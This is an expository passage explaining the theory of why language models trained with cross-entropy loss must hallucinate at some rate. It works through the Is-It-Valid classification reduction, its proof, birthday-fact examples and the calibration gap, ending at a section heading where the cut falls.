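# Statistical lower bounds on hallucination in generative models trained with cross-entropy loss

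## Density estimation, cross-entropy and what counts as an error

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and produces new text by sampling according to those probabilities. Some of that text is fluent and plausible but false, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

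The theory set out here gives a lower bound on how often a model would produce falsehoods even if every text in its training data were true. Other explanations of hallucination often start from false or outdated statements in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derived a bound for facts that follow no pattern. The 2025 paper, by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, extended the analysis to errors of every kind. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The bounds apply to the base model, which is the probability distribution produced by pretraining on a large body of text. Post-training then changes that distribution, often with the aim of reducing hallucination.

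### Learning a distribution from a sample

Suppose a process produces texts at random, each text x with probability p(x). A learner has no access to p. It receives only a sample of N texts from the process and must return a distribution p̂ that is close to p. Statisticians call this task density estimation, where "density" means a probability distribution. A simple case is estimating the six probabilities of a loaded die from a thousand rolls.

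Fitting a language model is the same task with vastly more possible outcomes. A thousand rolls of a die will probably show every face many times, but no sample of text comes close to covering all the texts that p can produce. The estimate p̂ therefore has to assign probability to texts outside the sample, some of which may be false. The distinction between the training distribution p and the training sample matters because a model can fit the sample perfectly and still be a poor estimate of p.

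The learner also gets only positive examples, since no text in the sample is labeled "false". In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that also has an oracle, such as a human judge, that reports whether a given text is valid. Ordinary pretraining has no such oracle, and they argued that any model trained without one faces inherent limits.

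### Whole documents and next tokens

Language models usually produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. This can seem to be the cause of hallucination, since a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, whether or not his birthday was in the training data.

As far as the statistics go, the word-by-word procedure makes no difference. Take a document of exactly three tokens, "Ada", "born", "May". Say the model gives "Ada" probability 0.02 as the first token, then "born" probability 0.5 after "Ada", then "May" probability 0.1 after "Ada born". The probability of the whole document is the product, 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001. In natural logarithms the product becomes a sum:

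log p̂(Ada born May) = −3.912 − 0.693 − 2.303 = −6.908

This is the logarithm of 0.001. The same holds for a document of any length, so training a model to predict each next token well is the same objective as training it to give whole documents high probability. We can also recover the next-token probabilities from any distribution over whole documents by division. A bound that holds for every distribution over documents therefore holds however the model generates them.

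Kalai and Vempala note that the equivalence ignores computation. An author can output a book one word after another, but writing it generally takes many drafts. A transformer (the usual neural network for language) does limited computation per token, so it may start sentences that it cannot truthfully finish. That would be a source of error beyond those the bounds describe.

### What training minimises

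The standard training objective is cross-entropy loss. For a model p̂ and a training distribution p it is

L(p̂) = Σₓ p(x) · (−log p̂(x)),

the average, over texts from p, of the negative log-probability that the model gives them. A model does well if it puts high probability on the texts that p produces often. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits the loss in two:

L(p̂) = Σₓ p(x) · (−log p(x)) + Σₓ p(x) · log( p(x) / p̂(x) )

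The first sum is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the texts are. It does not depend on the model, and no model's loss can fall below it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to p̂. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimising cross-entropy under p is therefore the same as minimising this divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) used this split to estimate the entropy of the data. As models of images, video and text grew, their loss fell along a power law towards a constant, which served as the estimate.

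Suppose p produces two true sentences, A and B, with probability ½ each, and a model gives them 0.4 each and a false sentence, C, the remaining 0.2. The entropy of p is log 2, about 0.693. The model's loss is −log 0.4, about 0.916, and the difference of 0.223 is the KL divergence. Because p never produces C, the probability of C does not appear in the loss, and giving C probability raises the loss only by reducing the probabilities of A and B. The loss would be the same if C were true and p still never produced it.

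All of this concerns the expected loss under p, which nobody can compute. Training instead uses the average of −log p̂(x) over the N texts in the sample. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper on the same kind of model, describes this average as an estimate of the cross-entropy. The estimate is unbiased for a model fixed in advance, but it tends to be too low for a model trained on that sample, with the extreme case being a model that has only memorised it. Low training loss is therefore weaker evidence that p̂ is close to p than the formula might suggest.

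### Valid outputs and errors

So far nothing separates true text from false. Kalai and colleagues add the distinction by dividing the set X of all plausible outputs into two parts that do not overlap, the valid set V and the error set E. The generative error rate is the probability that the base model puts on the error set:

err = p̂(E)

In the toy case above, err is 0.2. With prompts, each prompt c has a set of valid responses V_c and a set of erroneous responses E_c, and err is the average error rate over prompts, weighted by how often each one occurs. If a prompt asks for one person's birthday in a fixed format, and we ignore 29 February, E_c contains the 364 wrong dates. V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", because an abstention counts as valid.

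The error set E can include any kind of mistake. The paper's examples include "Greatings. How kan eye help?", a miscount of the letters in a word, and an invented birthday. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood, so the misspelt greeting is a generative error but not a hallucination. To study only hallucinations, one can restrict E to plausible outputs that contain at least one falsehood.

Loss and error rate are loosely connected. If p produces only valid texts, err is at most 1 − e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence from p to p̂ in natural-log units. This follows from the concavity of the logarithm, and the toy case meets the limit exactly. A model with a KL divergence of 0.01 per document would err at most 1% of the time. But the divergence accumulates over tokens, so an excess loss of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a document of a thousand tokens, and the bound then guarantees only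 that err is below 99.996%. A model can therefore have a low excess loss per token, the usual measure, and almost any error rate.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, cite a common definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but think the term has become too broad. They instead study "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition assumes a reference "world" against which the output is checked, and that evaluators should state which one they use.

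The statistical results do not depend on this dispute, because they hold for any division into V and E. They also apply under the rival definition of hallucination as output without grounding in the training data. True training data cannot ground a false statement, so every factual error is also ungrounded, and a lower bound on factual errors is also a lower bound on ungrounded output. The theory takes the division into V and E as given and cannot determine where to draw the line in practice.

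### The idealisations

The set-up assumes that X is finite, that the training distribution contains no errors (p(E) = 0), and that every output is clearly either valid or an error. No real model fully satisfies these assumptions.

Assuming a finite set of outputs is mostly a convenience, and limiting output length guarantees it. The central proof still relies on this assumption because it draws an error uniformly at random, and an infinite set has no uniform distribution. Kalai and Vempala's earlier model allowed infinitely many documents but only finitely many distinct pieces of information.

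The assumption that the training data contain no errors is the least realistic one, but it is deliberate. If a model still errs after learning only from true statements, bad data cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real data to push error rates higher. This is plausible, but they do not prove it, since their theorem assumes p(E) = 0. Kalai and Vempala say they could drop the assumption from their narrower bound on arbitrary facts with some extra notation.

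The clear line between valid and erroneous bends in some places and not in others:

- Nonsense. Most strings of characters are gibberish, and X leaves them out. The main theorem survives if one puts them back as a third set and counts any nonsense that the model produces as error, provided that p still produces only valid text.
- Long answers. A biography with one false sentence counts as an error, exactly like a biography with twenty. The theorem still applies, but err becomes a blunt measure. If each of twenty claims is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the rest, a third of the biographies land in the error set.
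- Missing context. A user asks about phones and means landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Prompt and response alone do not settle whether this is an error, and Kalai and colleagues leave such cases outside their definition.

### What a lower bound has to show

A lower bound on hallucination is a statement that any model meeting certain conditions has an error rate of at least a certain amount. Language models commonly give every string some positive probability, including every false one, so err is trivially above zero. Kalai and Vempala immediately set this observation aside. A useful bound has to give a rate, because an error rate of one in a trillion trillion is also above zero and no user would ever notice it.

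Hallucination can be inevitable and still be rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the argument from computability theory that no model can be right on every one of infinitely many inputs, but shows that the probability of a hallucination can still be made as small as one likes, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. This is consistent with the bounds of Kalai and colleagues, which concern what a model can achieve with the finite sample it has.

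Some models make no errors, which is an obstacle to proving any result of this kind. Vempala (2025) raises this objection to his own theorem in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. After telling the audience that a model which cannot distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate, he says this can't be true, because the model could answer "I don't know" every time. A model that picks a text from its error-free training sample and repeats it also has an error rate of zero, as does p itself, which produces only valid text by assumption.

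Any correct theorem must be consistent with all three of these examples. The abstaining model is a poor density estimate because it gives zero probability to nearly everything that p produces, which makes its expected loss infinite. The repeating model fits the sample but misses whatever p can produce outside it. The distribution p has no flaw, but learning it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. A proof therefore cannot use only the fact that data is finite, because the first two models can be built from finite data and never err. It also cannot use only closeness to p, because p matches itself exactly and makes no errors. It has to use both to show that a learner who tries to match p from a limited sample ends up putting probability on falsehoods.

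### Classification and reductions

Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound from binary classification, a task that looks easier than generation. In binary classification, a learner sees examples labelled + or − and must produce a rule that labels new ones. The misclassification rate is the probability that the rule mislabels an example drawn from a stated distribution. If the two labels are equally common and follow no pattern, no rule can be expected to do better on unseen examples than a coin toss, which has a rate of ½. The task is useful here because researchers in learning theory have studied the causes of misclassification for decades.

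The link between the two tasks is a reduction, a method for turning a solution of one problem into a solution of another. Mineiro and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, survey how reductions are used to build solutions. For example, one can sort pictures into ten kinds by training ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per kind, and combining their answers. A reduction can also show that a problem is hard. If every good solution of problem A yields a good solution of problem B, and B is hard, then A must be hard too. *Quantum classification* (2008) points out that reductions between learning problems, unlike those in complexity theory, do not try to measure computing time. They relate how well a learner can do on one task to how well it can do on another.

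Kalai and colleagues reduce the problem of telling valid text from invalid to the problem of generating valid text. They believe that nobody had previously reduced classification to density estimation. Their reduction uses only the probabilities that the base model assigns to texts.

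## Turning a generative model into a classifier of valid outputs

In this example, every prompt is the birthday question from earlier, with 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know" (IDK). Some people come up more often than others, and 30% of prompts concern people who never appear in the training sample. The training data contain only true birthdays and no IDKs.

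A base model trained on this data can memorise the birthday of everyone in the sample, but it cannot infer anyone else's because the birthdays follow no pattern. Suppose this model, called A, assigns equal probability to all 365 dates for each unseen person. It is wrong about an unseen person 364 times in 365, so its generative error rate is 0.3 × 364/365, or about 0.2992.

The sum is easy to compute here because the world is so simple. The theorem of Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang gives almost the same number by a method that also works when the sum can't be computed directly. The method starts from how well the model's probabilities separate valid responses from wrong ones.

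### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues call the classification task Is-It-Valid (IIV). Each item is a text with a hidden label, + for valid or − for erroneous. In their example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is labeled + and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is labeled −.

To produce an item, toss a fair coin and draw a prompt c with its usual probability μ(c). On heads, draw the response from the training distribution p, which by assumption produces only valid responses. On tails, pick one of the erroneous responses to c uniformly at random. This gives a distribution D over pairs of prompt and response:

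D(c, r) = μ(c) · p(r | c) / 2 if r is valid

D(c, r) = μ(c) / (2|E_c|) if r is an error

Here |E_c| is the number of erroneous responses to c. In the birthday example, half of the items pair a person with the right date and half with a random wrong date. IDK never appears because p never produces it.

The base model can serve as the classifier in this test without further training. Let K be the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The rule is to label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and erroneous otherwise. If a prompt has K wrong answers, drawing one uniformly at random produces each with probability 1/K. The rule therefore labels a response valid when the model estimates that it is more likely to have come from p than from the random draw.

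The IIV error, err_iiv, is the probability that this rule mislabels an item drawn from D. Model A gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels all of those dates as errors, including the right one. The rule labels every date correctly for people in the sample, since their right dates have probability 1 and their wrong dates have probability 0. The only mislabeled items are therefore the right dates of unseen people, which make up 30% of the valid half of D, so err_iiv is 0.15.

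### The inequality

Without prompts, the base model is a single distribution over texts and the threshold is 1/|E|. The result is Corollary 1 of the 2025 paper. For any p that produces only valid texts, and any base model p̂,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Theorem 1 is the version with prompts:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − k/K − δ

Here k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and k/K is the size ratio. The calibration gap δ is defined through the set of prompt–response pairs that the rule labels valid. Call that set Top, and call everything else Bottom. Then

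δ = | p̂(Top) − p(Top) |

δ is the difference between how often the model produces a response above the threshold and how often the training distribution does. Corollary 1 is the special case where the only prompt is empty. Both statements hold for any model architecture and training method.

For model A, Top contains the right dates of the people in the sample. Both the model and the training distribution produce these 70% of the time, so δ is zero. The size ratio is 2/364, or about 0.0055, because the only valid responses are the right date and IDK. The bound is 0.30 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.2945, a little below the true error rate of 0.2992.

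### The proof

The proof is short and uses nothing beyond addition. It starts by splitting both error rates at the threshold:

err = p̂(Top ∩ E) + p̂(Bottom ∩ E)

err_iiv = D(Top ∩ E) + D(Bottom ∩ V)

The first line holds because every error the model generates is either above or below the threshold. The second holds because the rule can misclassify a response only by accepting an error, which must lie in Top, or rejecting a valid response, which must lie in Bottom.

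Consider the errors above the threshold. Each has a model probability of more than 1/K given its prompt, so it contributes more than μ(c)/K to err. In the classification test the same response has weight μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K) because no prompt has fewer than K errors. Every such response therefore contributes at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the IIV error. Summing over all of them gives

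p̂(Top ∩ E) ≥ 2 · D(Top ∩ E)

Below the threshold the comparison is between different responses. The misclassified ones are valid, and the aim is to show that the model must be generating errors in their place. The argument has four steps:

1. The test gives each valid response half the probability that p gives it, so 2 · D(Bottom ∩ V) = p(Bottom ∩ V). Since p never produces errors, this equals p(Bottom).
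2. The model's total probability below the threshold is close to that of p. Top and Bottom together have probability 1 under both distributions, so the gap in Bottom is the same size as the gap in Top, and p̂(Bottom) ≥ p(Bottom) − δ.
3. Valid responses can account for only a little of the model's probability in Bottom. Each prompt has at most k of them, and each has probability at most 1/K, so together they hold at most k/K.
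4. Whatever remains of p̂(Bottom) must be on errors.

Putting the steps together gives

p̂(Bottom ∩ E) ≥ 2 · D(Bottom ∩ V) − k/K − δ

Adding this to the inequality for Top gives the theorem.

All of model A's errors are on responses below the threshold. The training distribution gives these responses a total probability of 0.3, all of it on the correct dates for unseen people. The model also gives them 0.3, but spreads it over 365 dates per person, so only 0.3/365, about 0.0008, goes to correct answers. The remaining 0.2992 is error. The bound is slightly lower than this because step 3 allows for the worst case, in which every person has two valid responses right at the threshold.

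### Where the 2 comes from

The factor of 2 is needed because the coin toss draws only half of the test items from p. A valid response that p produces 10% of the time therefore makes up only 5% of the test. If the model misses responses that make up 30% of what p produces, its classifier's error rate on the test rises by 15 percentage points, and doubling that gives the original 30.

The factor of 2 in the theorem cannot be much larger. Suppose nobody in the birthday world is in the training sample and model A guesses for everyone. Its classifier rejects every date, so its IIV error is ½. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973, and the theorem's lower bound is 1 − 0.0055 = 0.9945. A factor of even 2.01 would raise the bound to 0.9995, above the true error rate, and the theorem would be false. Kalai and colleagues note more generally that err_iiv can approach ½ when there is nothing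 to learn, while err can never exceed 1.

### Two models with a large calibration gap

Model A's approach is one of many ways to handle unseen people. Models B and C also memorise the sample, but for every unseen person, model B answers "1 January" with certainty and model C answers IDK. The figures below assume that true birthdays are spread evenly over the year.

| Model | Response for unseen people | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | True error rate |
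|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each of 365 dates equally often | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2945 | 0.2992 |
| B | Always 1 January | 0.30 | 0.2992 | −0.0047 | 0.2992 |
| C | Always IDK | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.0055 | 0 |

Models A and B are wrong equally often, since a fixed guess is right one time in 365, just like a random one. Yet the bound is nearly tight for A and useless for B. Model B gives each of its wrong dates a probability of 1, but the step of the proof that deals with Top uses only the fact that these probabilities exceed 1/364, so it leaves out almost all of B's error. B also puts no probability below the threshold, where p puts nearly 0.3, and δ measures this mismatch.

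Model C has almost the same δ but makes no errors, because it abstains. The bound is therefore uninformative when the calibration gap is large, and the model may err a great deal or not at all. However, a model that never errs must have a δ of at least 2 · err_iiv − k/K, which is 0.2945 in this world, so an error-free model that classifies no better than these three must be miscalibrated in this sense.

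The inequality holds for every model, including B and C, but the bound is positive only when δ is smaller than 2 · err_iiv − k/K. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, and both B and C would have infinite loss. Later papers sometimes state the result only for calibrated models, where the bound is useful. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), for example, describes it as a lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models, given by the error rate of an induced classifier.

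Proving that model B errs takes a different argument. *Innovation* (2026) bounds hallucination in terms of a model's innovation rate, the probability it puts on statements it has not observed. The intuition is that a model must either spread this probability over many candidates, as model A does, or concentrate it on a few, as model B does, and either way most of it will fall on false statements. In that framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never innovating, which is roughly what model C does by declining to name a date.

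### Why the classifier fails on unseen people

All three models have an IIV error of 0.15, although their classifiers accept different responses. Kalai and colleagues prove in the supplement to the *Nature* version that this holds beyond the example, using an argument they call the key trick. Training cannot depend on the birthday of a person who is absent from the sample, so we can treat that birthday as drawn after training has finished and the classifier is fixed.

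Suppose the classifier accepts m of the 365 dates for some unseen person and rejects the rest. The right date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the classifier rejects it with probability (365 − m)/365. On average, it also accepts a fraction m/365 of the wrong dates. These two error rates add up to 1 for any m, and each half of the test has weight ½, so the classifier's average error on that person is ½. With 30% of prompts about unseen people, err_iiv averages 0.15.

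Model A's guesses each have probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, but the same argument shows that the bound changes little if some of them rise above it. Suppose the model has an unfounded preference for half of the dates, giving them 10% more than an even share and the others 10% less. Half of the dates are now above the threshold, but err_iiv is still 0.15 on average, δ is only about 0.015, and the bound falls from 0.2945 to about 0.28.

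Outside settings like this one, err_iiv is the quantity that needs the most defence, because the theorem converts classification error into generation error without showing that any classification error exists. In slides for a talk at Stanford, *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Haupt (2025) thought the paper had made a good case that the two corrections are small, but was less sure that classification is hard. The doubt is fair for text in general. Spelling, for example, follows rules that a model can learn, so a good model's err_iiv on spelling should be small, and the theorem then implies very little. The doubt does not apply to birthdays, because no classifier can beat chance on a date that was drawn at random and never mentioned.

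The term err_iiv measures the error of one particular classifier, the one that thresholds the model's own probabilities. A separate classifier, trained on both valid and erroneous text, might do much better. To argue that every calibrated model must err on some kind of question, one has to show that no classifier could do well on it, or at least none that thresholds a model's probabilities. The birthday argument shows this for facts determined purely by chance.

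### Uniformly random errors

The classification test draws its errors uniformly, but real mistakes are not uniform. For example, people misremember a birthday by a day or swap the month and the day. A reader might suspect that the theorem depends on an artificial choice of error distribution.

The proof doesn't require errors to be drawn uniformly. It uses the distribution of errors only in the step that deals with Top, where it requires only that no single error is too likely. If the test draws each wrong answer with probability at most 1/K′, the same proof with a threshold of 1/K′ gives the same inequality with k/K′ as the size ratio, which makes the correction larger. For example, if the test uses only ten near-miss dates for each person, equally often, K′ is 10 and the size ratio is 0.2. The bound for model A then drops from 0.2945 to 0.10.

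The lower bound depends more on which outputs count as possible errors than on how the test draws them. Suppose the plausible outputs also include 99 misspellings for every wrong date, so that each prompt has 36,400 erroneous responses. Model A gives all of the misspellings zero probability, so it still errs 29.92% of the time. But the threshold has fallen to 1/36,400, and the probability A gives to each of the 365 dates for an unseen person is now above it. The classifier therefore correctly accepts the right date but wrongly accepts the others. Only 1% of the errors in the test are correctly spelt, so accepting these wrong dates adds little to the classifier's error rate. Twice err_iiv is now 0.003, and the lower bound falls from 0.2945 to about 0.0029.

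The theorem still holds, since 0.2992 is greater than 0.0029, but the bound is about a hundred times weaker because the test now consists mostly of easy questions. Moving the misspellings to the third set, for nonsense that the test never draws, restores the bound of 0.2945. The theorem holds for every choice of E, so we can look for the one that gives the strongest bound. In general, this is a set that contains the errors that are hard for the model to rule out and little else.

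This example also shows that the reduction works in only one direction. A well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors must do well on the IIV test, but a model that does well on the test may still generate them often. With the misspellings included, model A has an IIV error of only 0.15%, yet it gets almost every unseen birthday wrong.

### One threshold for every prompt

Corollary 1 uses a single threshold for all texts, which wastes information when some topics are more popular than others. Suppose the model makes unprompted statements of the form "X was born on Y" about M people. If an unseen person comes up ten times as often as average, statements about that person have a total probability of 10/M, and model A gives each date 10/(365M). This exceeds the threshold of 1/(364M), so the classifier accepts all 365 dates. But errors are drawn uniformly, regardless of popularity, so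 a draw lands on this person with probability only 1/M. The person therefore contributes nearly 10/M to the true error rate but only 1/M to the bound.

Theorem 1 fixes this by comparing the threshold with the probability of a response given its prompt, so a person's popularity doesn't affect the comparison. The test draws prompts at their usual frequencies for both valid and erroneous items.

The bound still has a different weakness. K is the minimum over all prompts and k is the maximum, so one unusual prompt can make the bound uninformative for all the others. If 1% of the prompts are yes-or-no questions with one wrong answer each, and the other 99% are unchanged, K falls from 364 to 1. With two valid responses per prompt, the size ratio k/K becomes 2, so the bound cannot be positive for any model.

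The proof does not require a single threshold. Each prompt can have its own, 1/|E_c|, with δ defined using those thresholds. The errors above the threshold still contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv, and the valid responses below it now have total probability at most the average of |V_c|/|E_c| over prompts. In the mixed example this average is about 0.025. If model A answers every yes-or-no question correctly, its bound rises to about 0.28, against a true error rate of about 0.296. One can also leave out the yes-or-no questions, apply the theorem to the birthdays alone and multiply the result by 0.99. The single threshold in the published theorem keeps the statement simple and weakens the bound only slightly when all the prompts are of a similar kind.

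### Few wrong answers and many phrasings

The size ratio in the bound accounts for lucky guesses. When there are hundreds of wrong answers for each valid one, a model that guesses is almost never right, so the correction is negligible. When there are few wrong answers, the correction can outweigh the other terms in the bound.

On a multiple-choice exam with four options and no IDK, a model that guesses evenly gives each option a probability of ¼. This is below the threshold of ⅓, so the classifier rejects them all and err_iiv is ½. The bound is 1 − ⅓ ≈ 0.67, and the true error rate is 0.75. Counting IDK as a valid response doubles the size ratio from ⅓ to ⅔, which lowers the bound to 0.33 even if the model never uses IDK. For true-or-false questions without IDK, the bound is zero, although a guesser's true error rate is ½. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for questions with exactly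 one valid answer, which does not fix the threshold at 1/K and also covers the true-or-false case.

The theorem gives no useful lower bound on errors for tasks with more valid responses than erroneous ones, such as writing a greeting. This is reasonable, because a model that picked a response at random would usually give a valid one.

Phrasing is a bigger problem because a fact can be stated in many ways. If each date has ten equally common phrasings, there are 3,640 wrong responses and 11 valid ones, counting a single IDK. The size ratio is about 0.003 and the bound for model A is 0.297, slightly better than before.

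In practice, however, some phrasings are more common than others. Suppose one standard phrasing accounts for 90% of uses and the other nine share the remaining 10%. Suppose also that model A has learnt these frequencies but not the unseen birthdays. For those birthdays, it gives each date in the standard phrasing a probability of about 0.0025, far above the threshold of 1/3,640, so the classifier accepts them all. It therefore wrongly accepts the tenth of the wrong responses that use the standard phrasing, and it wrongly rejects the right dates in rare phrasings. Each group adds 0.03 to 2 · err_iiv. The bound comes to about 0.057, while the model is still wrong 29.92% of the time. As with the misspelt dates, the gap arises because the test gives equal weight to a large number of improbable strings.

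Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way when they analyse arbitrary facts, and remark that one may expect even more hallucinations when there are several. That may be true of real error rates, but it does not follow from their inequality, and in this example more phrasings lower the error rate that the inequality guarantees. Merging all the responses that mean the same thing and adding up their probabilities solves this problem. The theorem holds for distributions over any finite set, including a set of meanings, so merging restores the original birthday setup and its bound of 0.2945. It also combines the many ways of saying "I don't know", which could otherwise outnumber the wrong dates and push the size ratio above 1. Merging is easy for dates but much harder for biographies, where someone has to decide whether two paragraphs make the same claims.

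### What was new in the reduction

Statisticians have long classified items by asking which of two distributions was more likely to produce them. The rule with threshold 1/K does this by comparing the model's estimate of p with a uniform distribution over errors. The reduction that Kalai and colleagues build on this rule links learning from labelled examples to learning without labels, and they claim it is new. Anyone who can estimate p well while avoiding errors can also solve the IIV problem. So if the IIV problem has no good solution, no calibrated model can avoid errors.

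Because of this inequality, explanations of misclassification also explain hallucination. If a classifier fails because the data contain no pattern, or because the model cannot represent the pattern, generation fails for the same reason. Kalai and Vempala proved their 2024 bound for arbitrary facts directly, without prompts or an option to abstain. A special case of the new theorem extends their bound to include both.

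### The version in *Nature*

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, leaves the inequality and its proof unchanged but renumbers the results, so citations of "Theorem 1" can be ambiguous. In *Nature*, Theorem 1 is the statement without prompts, formerly Corollary 1, and the statement with prompts is now Theorem 2, in the Methods section. Much of the new material concerns how benchmarks grade answers.

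Kalai and colleagues also made some smaller edits. They now write the condition on the training data as p(E) = 0 rather than p(V) = 1, which is equivalent as long as every output is either valid or an error. The two conditions differ when nonsense is a separate category, and in that case they keep p(V) = 1. They corrected the formula for the cross-entropy loss with prompts, which omitted the factor p(r | c) in the 2025 version, but the proof of the theorem never uses that formula. They also removed the remark that the constant 2 is relatively tight, although the reasoning behind it still holds.

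The 2025 paper introduced its analysis as showing that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them. The *Nature* version improves on this wording by limiting the claim to "calibrated LLMs". The restriction is needed because model C generates only valid outputs by abstaining, while its classifier does no better than chance on people absent from its training data.

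## Why cross-entropy training keeps the calibration gap small, and when it does not

Theorem 1 is uninformative for models with a large δ, such as B and C, and its proof does not guarantee that δ is small. The argument that real base models have a much smaller δ is based on how developers train them. It combines a short, correct calculation with an assumption about what training achieves, which only measurements can check.

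### Calibrated forecasts

Kalai and Vempala trace the idea of calibration to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 considered a forecaster announcing a chance of rain each day. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses.

There are also weaker checks. Suppose the forecast is 30% on a hundred days and 80% on another hundred, and it rains on 40 of the first hundred and 70 of the second. The average forecast is 55% and it rains on 55% of all days, so the forecasts are right on average. But on the days with a forecast above 50%, the average forecast is 80% and it rains on only 70% of them.

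Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary in machine learning, covers every level. It sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the difference between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. For this forecaster, the ECE is 10 percentage points.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the annual average chance of rain as every day's forecast is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

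### The gap at one threshold

The calibration gap δ is like the check on days with a forecast above 50%, but with a threshold of 1/K instead of 50%. In the birthday example, each pair of a person and a date is a "day", the model's probability for that date is the forecast, and it "rains" if the date is right. Averaged over people, p̂(Top) is the total probability the model gives to dates with forecasts above 1/364, and p(Top) is how often the right date is among them. The difference between the two is δ.

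A model can pass this check without learning anything. Suppose it gives each of the 366 plausible responses to a birthday question, including IDK, a probability of 1/366. None of them exceeds 1/364, so Top is empty, both distributions give it zero probability, and δ is 0. This model is wrong 99.45% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use the uniform distribution to show that δ can be zero even when p̂ is nowhere near p. This helps their argument because the bound is harder to escape when training has to achieve less for it to apply.

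A model can also have δ = 0 and be badly miscalibrated by stricter standards. For example, a model might give one wrong date a probability of 0.9 and the right date 0.1 for each person in its training sample. For unseen people, it spreads probability evenly across dates, as model A does. Both dates for a person in the sample are above the threshold, so Top has probability 0.7 under both the model and p, and δ is 0. But the dates with a probability of 0.9 are never right, so the ECE of the model's preferred answers is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

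Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound used a stricter measure than δ. In its simplest form, it groups together all statements to which the model gives exactly the same probability, and compares the total probability of each group B under the two distributions:

Mis = ½ · Σ_B | p(B) − p̂(B) |

Extended to prompts, this also comes to 0.63 for the muddled model. Real models rarely give two statements exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also define versions that use bins, for example ones that each hold about the same share of the model's output. With a single bin, however, their measure is the distance from the uniform distribution, and even a perfect model would count as miscalibrated.

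Top consists of whole groups of equally probable statements, so δ can never exceed the simplest form of Mis. A model that is calibrated in the 2024 sense therefore has δ = 0, but the muddled model is an example of one that has δ = 0 without being calibrated in that sense. So the 2025 theorem requires much less calibration than the 2024 theorem.

### Estimating the gap

One can estimate δ without judging whether any text is true. Kalai and colleagues describe an auditor who takes one set of texts from the training distribution and another generated by the model, and computes the model's probability for each text. The estimate of δ is the difference between the two sets in the fraction of texts whose probability exceeds the threshold. With 10,000 texts in each set, the standard error is at most about 0.007.

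The threshold is harder to obtain than the samples. For birthdays in a fixed format it is 1/364, but for documents in general 1/|E| is unknown, because nobody can count the plausible false documents. The auditor also has to merge different wordings of the same answer. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure, defined over pieces of information, may be intractable to compute for real models, and suggest testing it in synthetic settings where each fact has one standard description.

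### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model with a large δ could lower its loss by a simple change. Multiply the probability of every text in Top by a factor s, leave the rest alone, and divide everything by a constant so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Writing P for p(Top) and Q for p̂(Top), the new model is

p̂_s(x) = s · p̂(x) / (1 − Q + sQ) if x is in Top

p̂_s(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − Q + sQ) otherwise

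The expected loss is the average of −log p̂_s(x) over texts from p. A fraction P of these texts are in Top and gain log s in log-probability, and all of them lose the logarithm of the normalising constant. So

L(p̂_s) = L(p̂) − P · log s + log(1 − Q + sQ)

The derivative with respect to s is −P/s + Q/(1 − Q + sQ). At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, it equals Q − P, which has absolute value δ.

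If the model gives Top too much probability, the derivative is positive and a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If it gives Top too little, the derivative is negative and a factor slightly above 1 lowers the loss. When δ = 0, no factor lowers the loss. With prompts, one normalises the responses to each prompt separately but uses the same s for every prompt, and the derivative is again Q − P.

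The argument requires only a local condition, that this one-parameter change cannot improve the model, so it applies even to models far from the best possible one. The uniform distribution meets the condition because its Top is empty, although many other changes would lower its loss.

### What a gap costs

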